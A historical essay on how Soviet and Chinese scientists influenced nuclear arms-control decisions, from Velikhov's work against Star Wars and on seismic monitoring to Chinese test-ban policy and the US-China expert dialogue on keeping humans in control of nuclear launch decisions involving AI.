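Evgeny Velikhov (1935–2024) succeeded Artsimovich as head of the Soviet fusion programme. In the 1980s, unlike earlier scientists, he had a Party leader who wanted to hear his views on nuclear restraint. He was a vice-president of the Academy, spoke fluent English and had developed high-powered lasers. His work on lasers brought him into arms control, because weapons designers kept proposing to shoot down missiles with them and the leadership needed to know whether it would work.

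### Chelomey's shield in space

Soviet physicists had argued about space weapons since the late 1960s. In his 1989 article *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, Velikhov recalled that Artsimovich led the opposition and in 1969, with a colleague, defeated a proposal within the Academy to put particle beams in orbit. Warheads are small and built to survive the heat of re-entry, so a beam would have to find one and stay on it long enough to do damage. Velikhov's account gives Artsimovich a clearer part in Soviet decisions than the Pugwash record does, although Velikhov was his successor.

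Velikhov added that the government stopped its work on beam weapons at about the time of the ABM Treaty. That date is too early. Podvig reports in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that a large programme on lasers for missile defence ran until 1978, when the government ended it because the lasers did not perform well enough to stop a warhead.

Around 1980 the missile designer Vladimir Chelomey took Brezhnev a plan to defend the country with interceptor rockets stationed in space. Like Kapitsa and Sakharov, Chelomey was an academician who went straight to the Party leader, but he was asking for more weapons. Vitali Shabanov, a deputy defence minister, chaired a review in which Velikhov took part, and the government rejected the plan. In 1989 Velikhov credited the rejection to a number of scientists and military experts. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute,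 Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he described the review as his own assignment and said "we stopped this activity in 1979".

The decision saved a lot of money, but Soviet work on space weapons continued. In 1976 the government had started two projects for attacking satellites from orbit, a laser called Skif and a set of interceptors called Kaskad. Podvig found that both were still under development in the mid-1980s.

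### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

By his own account, Velikhov began advising the government on nuclear arms under Brezhnev. In the early 1980s Nikolai Inozemtsev, director of an Academy institute on world economics and politics, brought him into a group that met a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences twice a year. At these meetings Velikhov got to know Paul Doty and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticised American plans for missile defence.

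On 23 March 1983, about a week after one of these meetings, Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Velikhov told Spencer that after seeing Chelomey's plan he had warned the Americans to expect something similar, and that they had said it would never happen.

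He then organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat because, he said, independent American groups did not want to work with the official Academy. The committee was not very independent, since it was part of the Academy and one of the Academy's vice-presidents ran it. But it could deal with a wider range of Americans than the official exchange could.

Velikhov had three deputies. Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist, directed the Academy's Space Research Institute and later took over as committee chairman. Sergei Kapitsa, Pyotr's son, was an accelerator physicist with a popular weekly science programme on television. His part was mostly public. In 1983 he appeared on American television from Moscow to discuss nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The third, Andrei Kokoshin, was an engineer who had become a military historian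 at the Academy's institute for the study of the United States and Canada.

The committee wrote to American scientists, who had taught Soviet colleagues to distrust missile defence in the 1960s, to ask whether they had changed their minds. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, replied that it wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Frank von Hippel, its chairman, went to Moscow that November. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a memoir by three of the participants, describes the visits that followed.

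The Soviet scientists had some success before Gorbachev came to power. In August 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Party leader, announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons. Velikhov said that he had discussed the idea with Marshal Akhromeyev and that Garwin had written to Andropov. Podvig accepts that the scientists had some effect but also sees the announcement as part of an older Soviet campaign against weapons in space. Andropov gave up little, because the Soviet Union already had an anti-satellite weapon in service and the Americans had not yet tested theirs in flight. Congress responded by refusing, from 1985, to fund tests against objects in space.

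In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, a younger member of the leadership, on a visit to Britain. After the trip Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who became general secretary in March 1985.

### Countermeasures to Star Wars

SDI was meant to destroy missiles soon after launch as well as later in flight. For its first few minutes a missile is one large target with a bright flame, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. A defence that hits it then avoids the problem of telling balloons from warheads, but it needs weapons in orbit, which have weaknesses of their own. Soviet engineers studied several ways to exploit these:

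- engines that burn out sooner, so that the defence has less time to aim and fire;
- a missile body that spins, so that a laser heats its whole circumference and not just one side;
- a coating that absorbs heat;
- several second stages on one missile, so that it splits into many targets early in its flight;
- weapons to attack the satellites themselves.

Spinning a missile spreads a laser's heat around its circumference, which is about three times its width. If the beam covers the missile's full width, spinning cuts the average heating of the worst-hit strip to about a third, so the laser must be about three times as powerful or fire for three times as long to do the same damage. Designers also studied a version of the heavy SS-18 missile that would have carried eight second stages.

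In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study for the committee that recommended countermeasures of this sort over a Soviet copy of SDI, an approach they called an asymmetric response. Velikhov found it awkward to explain why the Soviet Union should object to SDI if the system could not work. He answered that the attempt alone would undermine the ABM Treaty and stop the reduction of nuclear weapons.

The 1984 study also had a chapter on orbiting weapons that could hit targets on the ground. Spinning missiles, a countermeasure to the shield, would not protect a command post from a laser. So the scientists who told the leadership that the shield would fail also gave it a reason to fear the programme. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon.

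Velikhov also chaired a secret study for the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the arms industry. The study concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000. But on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two very large research programmes, one on ground-based missile defences and the other on weapons in space. The programmes were meant to make the Soviet Union technically ready by 1995 to build a layered defence much like the one Reagan wanted.

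Podvig found these decisions in the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a member of the Central Committee's staff who dealt with the defence industry. Podvig judges that leaders who doubted the value of missile defence had no worked-out alternative to the industry's plan. The scientists may even have helped the industry by recommending further research on beams in their reports. Velikhov told Spencer that the ministries believed the Americans would succeed and pressed that view on Gorbachev, and he admitted, "I was not strong enough to counteract it".

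He also told her that the Soviet Union had spent no money on Star Wars, which seems to conflict with the programmes of July 1985. He was closer to the truth when he denied that the race had ruined the Soviet economy. Podvig found that most of the projects were older ones under a new heading, that few got beyond plans on paper, and that the added cost was small.

The asymmetric response became a full programme only after Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered large cuts in offensive missiles there, but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the meeting ended, the Politburo told the military and industry to speed up work on countermeasures. In July 1987 they presented detailed plans that relied mainly on proven technology and were fairly cheap.

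Meanwhile the leadership was losing interest in matching the Americans. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons trials on a Skif test spacecraft. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

Podvig thinks the countermeasure plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms reductions, although the military never had to make the planned changes to its missiles. Gorbachev therefore took the scientists' advice about two years after he first received it, and only when the design bureaus stood to gain work from it. Similarly, Slavsky's ministry had accepted the partial test ban in 1963 because it could go on designing bombs.

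### Sakharov's argument for separate agreements

After Reykjavik, the Soviet Union still made missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Spencer asked Velikhov whether he had urged Gorbachev to ignore SDI and make the cuts anyway, and Velikhov said he had not.

Gorbachev released Sakharov from exile in December 1986. The following February, Sakharov spoke at a forum in Moscow that Velikhov had helped organise and Gorbachev attended. He argued that Star Wars would fail without any Soviet effort to stop it, and that the Soviet Union should not delay missile cuts to get a deal on space weapons. Within weeks Gorbachev stopped making cuts to intermediate-range missiles conditional on such a deal. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

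Sakharov's advice may not have prompted the change, despite the timing. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, recommended the same change in a memorandum that month. Velikhov also recalled that Gorbachev had at first wanted to keep the missiles in Europe separate from SDI and had then changed his mind. Sakharov had not worked on weapons for almost twenty years, so he probably told Gorbachev little he didn't already know. He did make the concession easier to defend, since nobody could accuse a man just back from exile of repeating the official line. Gorbachev took only part of his advice, and the Soviet side went on tying cuts in long-range missiles to space weapons until 1989.

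### The halt in nuclear tests

In July 1985, the same month he approved the two programmes on missile defence and space weapons, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it. Reagan did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, into early 1987.

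Velikhov and his American counterparts discussed a complete test ban in the spring of 1983, so he was interested in one well before Gorbachev came to power. But neither Velikhov nor von Hippel and his co-authors claim in their accounts that Velikhov proposed Gorbachev's halt to testing. Gorbachev could easily have thought of it himself, since Khrushchev had also halted testing in 1958.

American officials gave two main reasons for refusing. They said that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after deploying a new generation of warheads, which the United States still had to match, and that nobody could verify a halt. The first objection resembled the Western reply to Khrushchev, and scientists could answer only the second.

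The dispute over verification concerned small underground tests. A country might muffle a test by conducting it in a huge, deep cavern, and American opponents of a ban claimed that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. Seismologists replied that instruments could detect much smaller explosions if they recorded higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes. For example, on 14 September 1979, instruments in Norway picked up a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan within about a minute of each other. The earthquake hides the explosion in the band from 1.2 to 3.2 cycles per second, but it is faint in the band from 3.2 to 5.2, where the explosion appears as a sharp peak. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this recording in July 1986.

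Gorbachev also had to defend the testing halt at home. By the spring of 1986 he was under pressure to resume testing, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). Velikhov supported the halt and wanted to show that outsiders could verify it.

### American seismologists at Semipalatinsk

In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, paid for by people and organisations worried about nuclear war. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he told the audience. Twelve years later he told Spencer that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and gone to Copenhagen with his agreement.

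Von Hippel looked for Western groups that might take part, and in May 1986 he and Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed putting seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the main American one, in Nevada. Velikhov spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed an agreement. The first Americans reached Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July.

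The Soviet military strongly opposed the project. Velikhov recalled hearing that stations 300 kilometres from the test site were too close and that the plan was high treason. Other officials objected that the Americans were offering nothing similar in return. To satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to switch off the monitors if the Soviet Union resumed testing. The stations could therefore support Gorbachev's claim that testing had stopped, but could not record any later Soviet tests.

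The Politburo discussed the stations after a tense session on the Chernobyl reactor accident. Velikhov said that Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador and by then a Central Committee secretary, had promised his support, but the members asked for more study. The Americans were already in Kazakhstan. After the others left, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do. Gorbachev gave no clear answer, and Velikhov went ahead.

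Velikhov had given a milder account in his 1989 article. He wrote that the Americans began work a week before final permission came because the Soviet side was so sure the government would agree. He left out the quarrel, perhaps because he was then a member of the Central Committee and the article was adapted from one for a Foreign Ministry magazine. Hoffman published the Central Committee's written permission, which also ordered the propaganda department to exploit the project.

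The scientists had more influence on this decision than on the other two. They designed the project, found the American partner and moved before the Politburo had agreed. In his argument about centralised states, Evangelista emphasises how much a leader can do by giving an order, but in this case Gorbachev helped by letting the scientists act without one. That also left him free to blame Velikhov if the plan went wrong.

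The stations could reliably detect a chemical explosion of only ten tons from 650 kilometres away in Kazakhstan and from 300 kilometres away in the United States. The range was longer in Kazakhstan because the hard rock at Semipalatinsk carries vibrations well, while the looser ground in Nevada absorbs more of them.

This mattered because the United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Americans based the accusation on the strength of seismic signals from Soviet tests, which they judged by their experience in Nevada. Velikhov said that the ground in Nevada weakened a signal twice as much as the ground in Kazakhstan. If, to simplify, a signal's strength is proportional to the size of the explosion, a legal test of 100 kilotons in Kazakhstan would look like one of 200 kilotons to someone who assumed Nevada's geology.

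Getting Soviet seismologists into Nevada took two more years. Velikhov told Spencer that he had succeeded by sending Reagan a letter through Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency. Earlier, in 1989, he had explained it less personally, saying that two senior Pentagon officials had resigned and official talks on testing had restarted.

The project's main political effect was in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not agree. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress did not force an end to American tests until 1992, in a law that also required talks on a complete ban. Negotiators, including China's, concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force. Von Hippel and his co-authors can reasonably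 say that the stations helped, but both the law and the treaty came after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

By 1989 the Soviet and American governments were negotiating cuts in long-range weapons. Soviet officials wanted to include nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the Americans said inspectors could not tell these from ordinary cruise missiles without intrusive checks. To test this, Velikhov and Cochran borrowed the cruiser *Slava* on 5 July 1989, with Gorbachev's backing and with one nuclear-armed missile in a launcher. Instruments on a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead as far as 70 metres away. Americans on deck measured its gamma rays, whose pattern is characteristic of the materials inside.

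The trial showed that detection was possible at close range. But according to a note by von Hippel in Spencer's transcript, Velikhov had earlier accepted a false claim that warheads could be detected from kilometres away, and had repeated it to Gorbachev. In Physics Today that November, von Hippel wrote that the sudden rise of some Soviet scientists to top advisory positions brought great opportunities but also some risks. Gorbachev could not check such a claim himself, and few people around him could have corrected Velikhov.

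### What Gorbachev already wanted

Much of this record comes from Velikhov, Sagdeev, von Hippel and Cochran. They worked together for years and shared a cause, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses would be. Kataev's papers are a useful check, and they suggest the scientists had less influence, especially in July 1985. But the papers are also biased, because defence department staff had no reason to record private conversations between Gorbachev and Velikhov.

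A sceptic can explain most of the decisions without the scientists' influence. Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race and reduce its burden on the economy, and he drew on advisers who agreed with him. If Velikhov had favoured a Soviet Star Wars, Gorbachev could have turned to Sagdeev. This account explains the halt in testing very well, and it probably explains much of the change in policy on SDI, since Gorbachev had political reasons to want an agreement with Reagan.

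Gorbachev's desire for a halt to testing explains the seismic stations less well. He still needed a way to answer the charge that nobody could verify a halt, and his own officials could not have brought in a private American group as quickly as Velikhov did. Velikhov also did not adopt his views on missile defence to please Gorbachev, since he had already held them under Brezhnev and Andropov, when he could not have known that Gorbachev would come to power.

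Velikhov did not always get his way under Gorbachev either. The Pentagon had published a drawing of a laser firing into the sky from Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, and claimed that the lasers there could attack satellites. On 7 February 1987 Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev invite Americans to see them. The Central Committee refused five days later, after its staff warned that visitors would realise how old the equipment was. Velikhov kept trying, and in July 1989 he took an American delegation there. The strongest laser they saw produced 20 kilowatts, a hundredth of the power of one the Americans had built in New Mexico.

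By then Velikhov's influence was nearly over. He never held an official post as Gorbachev's adviser, so his access depended on Gorbachev's willingness to see him. He told Spencer that Gorbachev "turned to the right" and gave other men control of the military questions Velikhov had hoped to work on, and that the two lost contact in the last two years of Gorbachev's presidency.

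## Chinese experts and nuclear decisions: the test ban and human control of launch

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985, which Velikhov worked to defend, alarmed weapons scientists in China. They were still designing a new generation of warheads and feared that a permanent ban would come before they finished. In 1986 they asked the leadership to speed up testing, and it agreed. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese experts had discussed both the test ban and human control with Americans beforehand.

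### The report of 1986

Deng Jiaxian became director of China's nuclear weapons design institute in 1979, and Yu Min led its theoretical work. The institute was trying to make a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast, and smaller warheads for long-range missiles. Ray (2015) traced both projects in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, largely through Chinese publications. A test in December 1984 showed that the underlying principles worked, but the scientists did not yet have designs that the armed forces could use. China then stopped testing for thirty months.

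The scientists had some reason to fear that testing would not start again. Zhang Aiping, the general who had championed the neutron bomb, retired in September 1985. According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019), the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping, overruled the weapons programme in 1986 and gave up atmospheric tests because of international pressure. The same pressure could end other kinds of testing too.

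Deng Jiaxian was dying of cancer that year. He called Yu Min and another colleague, Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and they wrote a report to the Party's Central Committee. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need tests. Those powers would then lose little from a ban, and political pressure for one could grow. China still lacked a finished design for a small warhead, so they argued that it should test faster while it could.

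The authors bypassed the bureaucracy and used personal ties to get the report directly to Deng Xiaoping. Ray suggests they may have done so because their superiors had lost political standing. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money. Wang Daheng, another veteran of the nuclear programme, used a similar route for a proposal on high technology, giving it to a former office-mate who had married Deng's daughter. The proposal became the 863 programme, a large state research effort that began in March 1986.

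Zhu Guangya, the chief organiser of the bomb project, had made much the same argument in 1963, when Premier Zhou Enlai asked him to report on the partial test ban that Khrushchev had just signed. In his report, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu wrote that the Americans and Soviets had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had yet to explode its first bomb. By 1986 this view was more than twenty years old, and Chinese weapons scientists had reached it without help from foreign colleagues. They had little contact with the West after the Communists took power in 1949, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

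Testing sped up only in the 1990s. By Ray's count, China carried out five tests between October 1982 and December 1984, two from 1985 to 1989, and eleven from 1990 to 1996. So the report's main effect at first was probably to get testing restarted and funded. The scientists could not count on either, because Deng Xiaoping was cutting the army by a million people and moving resources to the civilian economy.

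He was already receptive to the report's argument. On a visit to the institute in 1966, he had told its staff that China must do whatever others had done. But he had since let testing lapse, and the report gave him a technical reason to hurry. The leadership also approved the scientists' document, whereas nobody has found a comparable approval of Sakharov's letter on missile defence or of any recommendation by Millionshchikov. This is therefore one of the better-documented cases of scientists influencing a closed decision, though they influenced it in favour of more testing. By contrast, when Kurchatov flew to Yalta in 1958 to ask for fewer tests, Khrushchev refused.

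Chinese scientists who argued for restraint had less success. In 1977 the physicist Huang Zuqia objected that the neutron bomb had little military use and would not work against tanks with special armour. Liu Huaqiu, an analyst who had written the first internal study of the weapon, argued in 1988 that it contradicted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He also argued that it made no sense on a thinly populated border and that the money would be better spent on precision-guided conventional weapons. China still tested the neutron bomb on 29 September 1988.

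There is no evidence that China ever deployed the neutron bomb, so the outcome partly matches Liu's advice. He had accepted that China should master the technology and keep it in reserve, which is what it did. But relations with the Soviet Union had improved by then, and the leadership had less need of a weapon to stop Soviet tanks.

### Panofsky in Beijing

Eight days after that test, six Chinese experts met a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences to discuss arms control. The Americans came from the committee through which Velikhov had got to know Doty and Garwin. Its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, was a particle physicist from Stanford who was advising the Chinese government on a collider in Beijing. He had proposed talks like those with the Soviets during a visit in May 1988.

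Wang reconstructed that visit from Panofsky's diary and a transcript. On 23 May Panofsky met about thirty people, including Yu Min and Hu Side. Zhu Guangya, whose approval he needed, stayed away, so T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, invited both men to lunch the next day. Lee had known Zhu since at least 1946, when the Nationalist government sent them and a few other students to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs, though the Americans would not teach them. Zhu told Panofsky that the idea had some "political sensitivity" but that he would do his best.

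Hu Side later recalled that Zhu had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission. During the two days of talks in October, the Chinese team reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky gave Zhu a summary of the discussions and was puzzled that he showed no interest in the details.

In 1991 Zhu set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control as a permanent counterpart to the American committee and became its chairman. The group belonged first to the state commission for defence science and later to a nominally private peace association, but all its members worked for the government. The Soviet state had controlled its Pugwash delegates in a similar way. However, Millionshchikov had to carry American arguments to the people who made the weapons, whereas in China the weapons makers took part in the talks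 themselves. The Americans could therefore try to persuade them directly, but the weapons makers also had their own programme to protect.

Their views on test limits show both expertise and self-interest. A hydrogen bomb contains a small fission bomb, called the primary, that sets off the rest. Hu Side told the Americans that a treaty limiting tests to ten kilotons would have little military meaning, because the primary is the main problem for designers and usually yields less than that. Designers could keep improving primaries under the limit. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their testing to between one and three tests a year, which would have restrained them considerably and brought them down to about China's own rate.

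When the two groups met in California in October 1991, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons. Both sides agreed that the weapons should serve only to deter others from using them. This was close to China's official policy, though striking from the organiser of China's bomb project, and the Americans had moved further from their government's position than Zhu had from his.

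In 1992 the United States proposed a complete test ban, as Zhu and his colleagues had expected. They persuaded their government to begin another accelerated series of tests. Wang writes that they used their knowledge of international arms control to advise on both making and limiting weapons. Contact with American scientists may therefore have helped Chinese designers judge how much time they had left to test, though probably only a little, since Congress set out its plans for ending American tests in a public law that year.

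### Why China signed in 1996

China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium within hours. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September. By then it had conducted 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, according to Kulacki's *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*.

The United States disputes that China's 1996 test was its last. Alam and Singh (2026) report that in February 2026 an American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The evidence American officials have released consists of two small seismic events about twelve seconds apart, with a magnitude of roughly 2.75 (Weitz, *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*). The officials believe that China muffled the explosion in a cavity, the method that opponents of a test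 ban had warned about in the 1980s.

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has asked whether China's arms control policy changed through learning or adaptation. Learning means that a government's aims change, often because its experts' aims have changed, while adaptation means that it keeps its aims but changes its tactics under pressure from others.

The timing of the signature suggests adaptation. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that in October 1994 Chinese officials were arguing that China had the fewest warheads of the nuclear powers and needed tests to close the technological gap, and that they promised to stop by 1996. In 1995 Christopher Bellamy of *The Independent* wrote that China was taking its last opportunity to show that it could build smaller warheads. Khrushchev had likewise stopped testing each time his laboratories finished a series. On this reading, Deng Jiaxian's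 report had served its purpose, and China could sign without giving up tests it still needed.

American participants in the talks claim more influence. Garwin has counted China's signature of the test ban among their achievements, but did not explain how they brought it about. Panofsky's claim was more specific. China wanted the right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, and he had argued that they were not worth the cost. He believed this argument probably helped persuade Beijing to drop its objections and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had defended such explosions, did change his mind, but he said he did so because of the pollution they would cause and that Panofsky had not persuaded him.

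The test-ban negotiations fit poorly with Panofsky's claim. In June 1996, only weeks before the treaty deadline, China was still demanding the right to peaceful explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, then accepted a temporary ban, to be reconsidered at a review conference in about ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Treaty Talks, Drops Call for Nuclear Tests*. If the scientists had convinced the government by 1992 that these explosions were worthless, the only reason for its diplomats to defend them for four more years was to trade them for concessions.

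The talks had a clearer effect on who advised the government. In September 1990, before the California meeting, Zhu held a meeting to expand the arms control staff. He made arms control physics a branch of applied physics and had students trained in it. China therefore entered the test-ban negotiations with specialists who could tell its leaders what a treaty would prevent and whether others could cheat. Some of them stayed in the field for decades. Hu Side, by then an academician and a former head of the weapons laboratory, is on the participant list for another unofficial meeting with Americans 27 years after he helped write the report for Deng Xiaoping (Pacific Forum, 2013).

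Adaptation explains the timing of China's signature better than the decision to sign. China could have paused testing while keeping the option to resume, but it accepted a treaty with no end date after 45 tests, a twenty-third as many as the United States had carried out. Staying outside the treaty would have done China considerable diplomatic harm, which may be enough to explain the decision. But leaders deciding whether 45 tests were sufficient would have had to ask the weapons designers, who had spent eight years discussing that kind of question with Americans.

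### Fu Ying and the dialogue on military AI

Unofficial talks on nuclear weapons continued after 1996 without much result. According to CGSR, a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory, an American defence agency spent about $5 million on one series over fifteen years and stopped in 2019, partly because China still would not agree to official talks. Passing experts' opinions to senior officials could also do harm. At one meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Someone then summarised the Chinese experts' opinions for senior officials. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks it highly likely that those opinions contributed to the leadership's decision to suspend official talks.

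The dialogue on military AI began in this discouraging period. Fu Ying, who led it on the Chinese side, is a diplomat by training who served as ambassador to Australia and Britain and then as a vice foreign minister. She later headed Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and in 2025 she helped launch CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Her standing came from government service, so she did not need a scientific reputation to get officials to listen.

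The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested the talks to Fu Ying at a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) lists the first three meetings, held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. John Allen, her co-author, was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon under secretary for policy under Biden, later took over the American side. The two teams had met fourteen times by June 2026.

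Several participants described their methods at a public Brookings event, transcribed as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Most of them were scholars of security and technology policy. The Chinese side drew on a pool of nearly thirty experts, who also met among themselves. For the first few years the group published little and exchanged private memoranda before its meetings.

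Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful memoranda were those in which each side described how it expected AI systems to fail. If each military believes the other does not understand the technology's faults, it will expect its rival to deploy unsafe systems quickly and will be tempted to do the same. Exchanging papers that show both sides know about the faults removes that excuse for rushing, at least among those who read them.

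The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote many of them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The first set included one about AI and nuclear weapons, which she had expected to be too sensitive. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams and tried to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI system made a mistake. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cybersecurity specialist, remembered that nobody wanted things to get out of control and that almost everyone insisted on keeping humans in charge.

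The two sides found it harder to agree on terms. In August 2024 they published parallel glossaries of AI terms, each with its own definitions. Participants have called these a joint achievement, but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) pointed out that no agreed glossary yet existed. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the Americans did not use. The Chinese experts were also more doubtful that anyone would soon, or ever, build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across most mental tasks.

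### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

The Chinese and American presidents met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate*, describe a broader agreement, in which the two countries also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The Tsinghua centre does not read it that way. In its researchers' essay collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and says that both countries should consider the possible benefits of using it there.

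The two readings differ greatly. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and reports an incoming attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond. He makes the decision himself, so both countries would be keeping to the principle, but he has very little time to find out whether the report is wrong. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, makes the related point that who controls the button is less of a problem than the AI embedded at many points in the systems around that person.

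At the Brookings event, Kahl linked the agreement to the dialogue. He said the two teams had agreed on several points, including keeping humans in control of launch decisions, and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had endorsed this one. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks, went further and credited the progress to the glossary. Neither man described how the idea got from the meetings to the two governments, and Kahl claimed only that the experts had agreed on the principle before the presidents did. Forrest's claim is doubtful, since the glossaries came out three months before Lima and did not settle what human control means.

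On the American side, the idea may well have passed from the government to the dialogue. The US government had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief at the time and could have brought the principle with him. Officials also had their own channel by May 2024, when the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva.

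China's agreement needs explaining. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (July 2024) judged a formal pact between the two countries on the subject highly implausible. The Lima agreement fell short of a pact because it included no inspections or definitions, but it was still more than many observers expected. Fu Ying knew the foreign ministry well and could have told its officials that the Americans were serious and that the principle would require little of China. No public document shows that she or anyone else in the dialogue did so.

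Xi also had good reasons of his own to agree. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so it has less need than other powers to decide very quickly. He commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, and a machine that could launch missiles would take that authority away from him. Probably few limits on AI would be easier for a leader with so much personal power to accept. Like the partial test ban of 1963, the agreement stopped neither side from doing what it most wanted to do.

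In another unofficial project, Chinese experts and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a report on the danger that cyberattacks could disable or confuse nuclear command systems. The participants asked both governments to pay attention to the problem, but Jiang (2026) finds that their points did not appear in any policy outcome. The two projects involved the same kinds of people and dealt with related risks. But restraint in cyberspace would have required each country to keep out of networks that its intelligence services want to enter, and to trust that the other was doing the same. This suggests that the quality of the talks mattered less than how little the Lima principle required of either country.

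The later record on military AI is thin. After their meeting in Busan in 2025, China and the United States said they would advance cooperation on AI in general. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to begin a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China has repeated in position papers that military AI should stay under human control, and it wants the United Nations to write the rules. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that a global convention was unrealistic for now, but that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear command.

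In June 2026 Sun advised both governments to deepen their existing principle before attempting substantive military talks. He proposed breaking nuclear systems and crises into separate steps, so that the two sides could identify where AI is dangerous and agree on red lines there. Britain, France and Russia could adopt the principle as well. He thought unofficial dialogues should start working out whether it could also cover non-nuclear strategic weapons.

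## Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin: joint statements with foreign scientists

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are computer scientists who have given their warnings in public, whereas Fu Ying's dialogue on military AI relied mostly on policy scholars, who exchanged their papers in private. In October 2023, Yao, Zhang and two foreign colleagues started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign joint statements. The fifth meeting took place in April 2026.

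### Two careers

Yao was born in China and spent thirty years at American universities. Some of his best-known work concerns procedures that make random choices. He showed that if every fixed procedure does badly on a given random mix of problems, no randomised one can guarantee to do better. In 2004 he moved to Tsinghua, where he created the Yao Class, an extremely selective undergraduate programme. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that the programme's graduates have founded leading AI start-ups, and calls Yao perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

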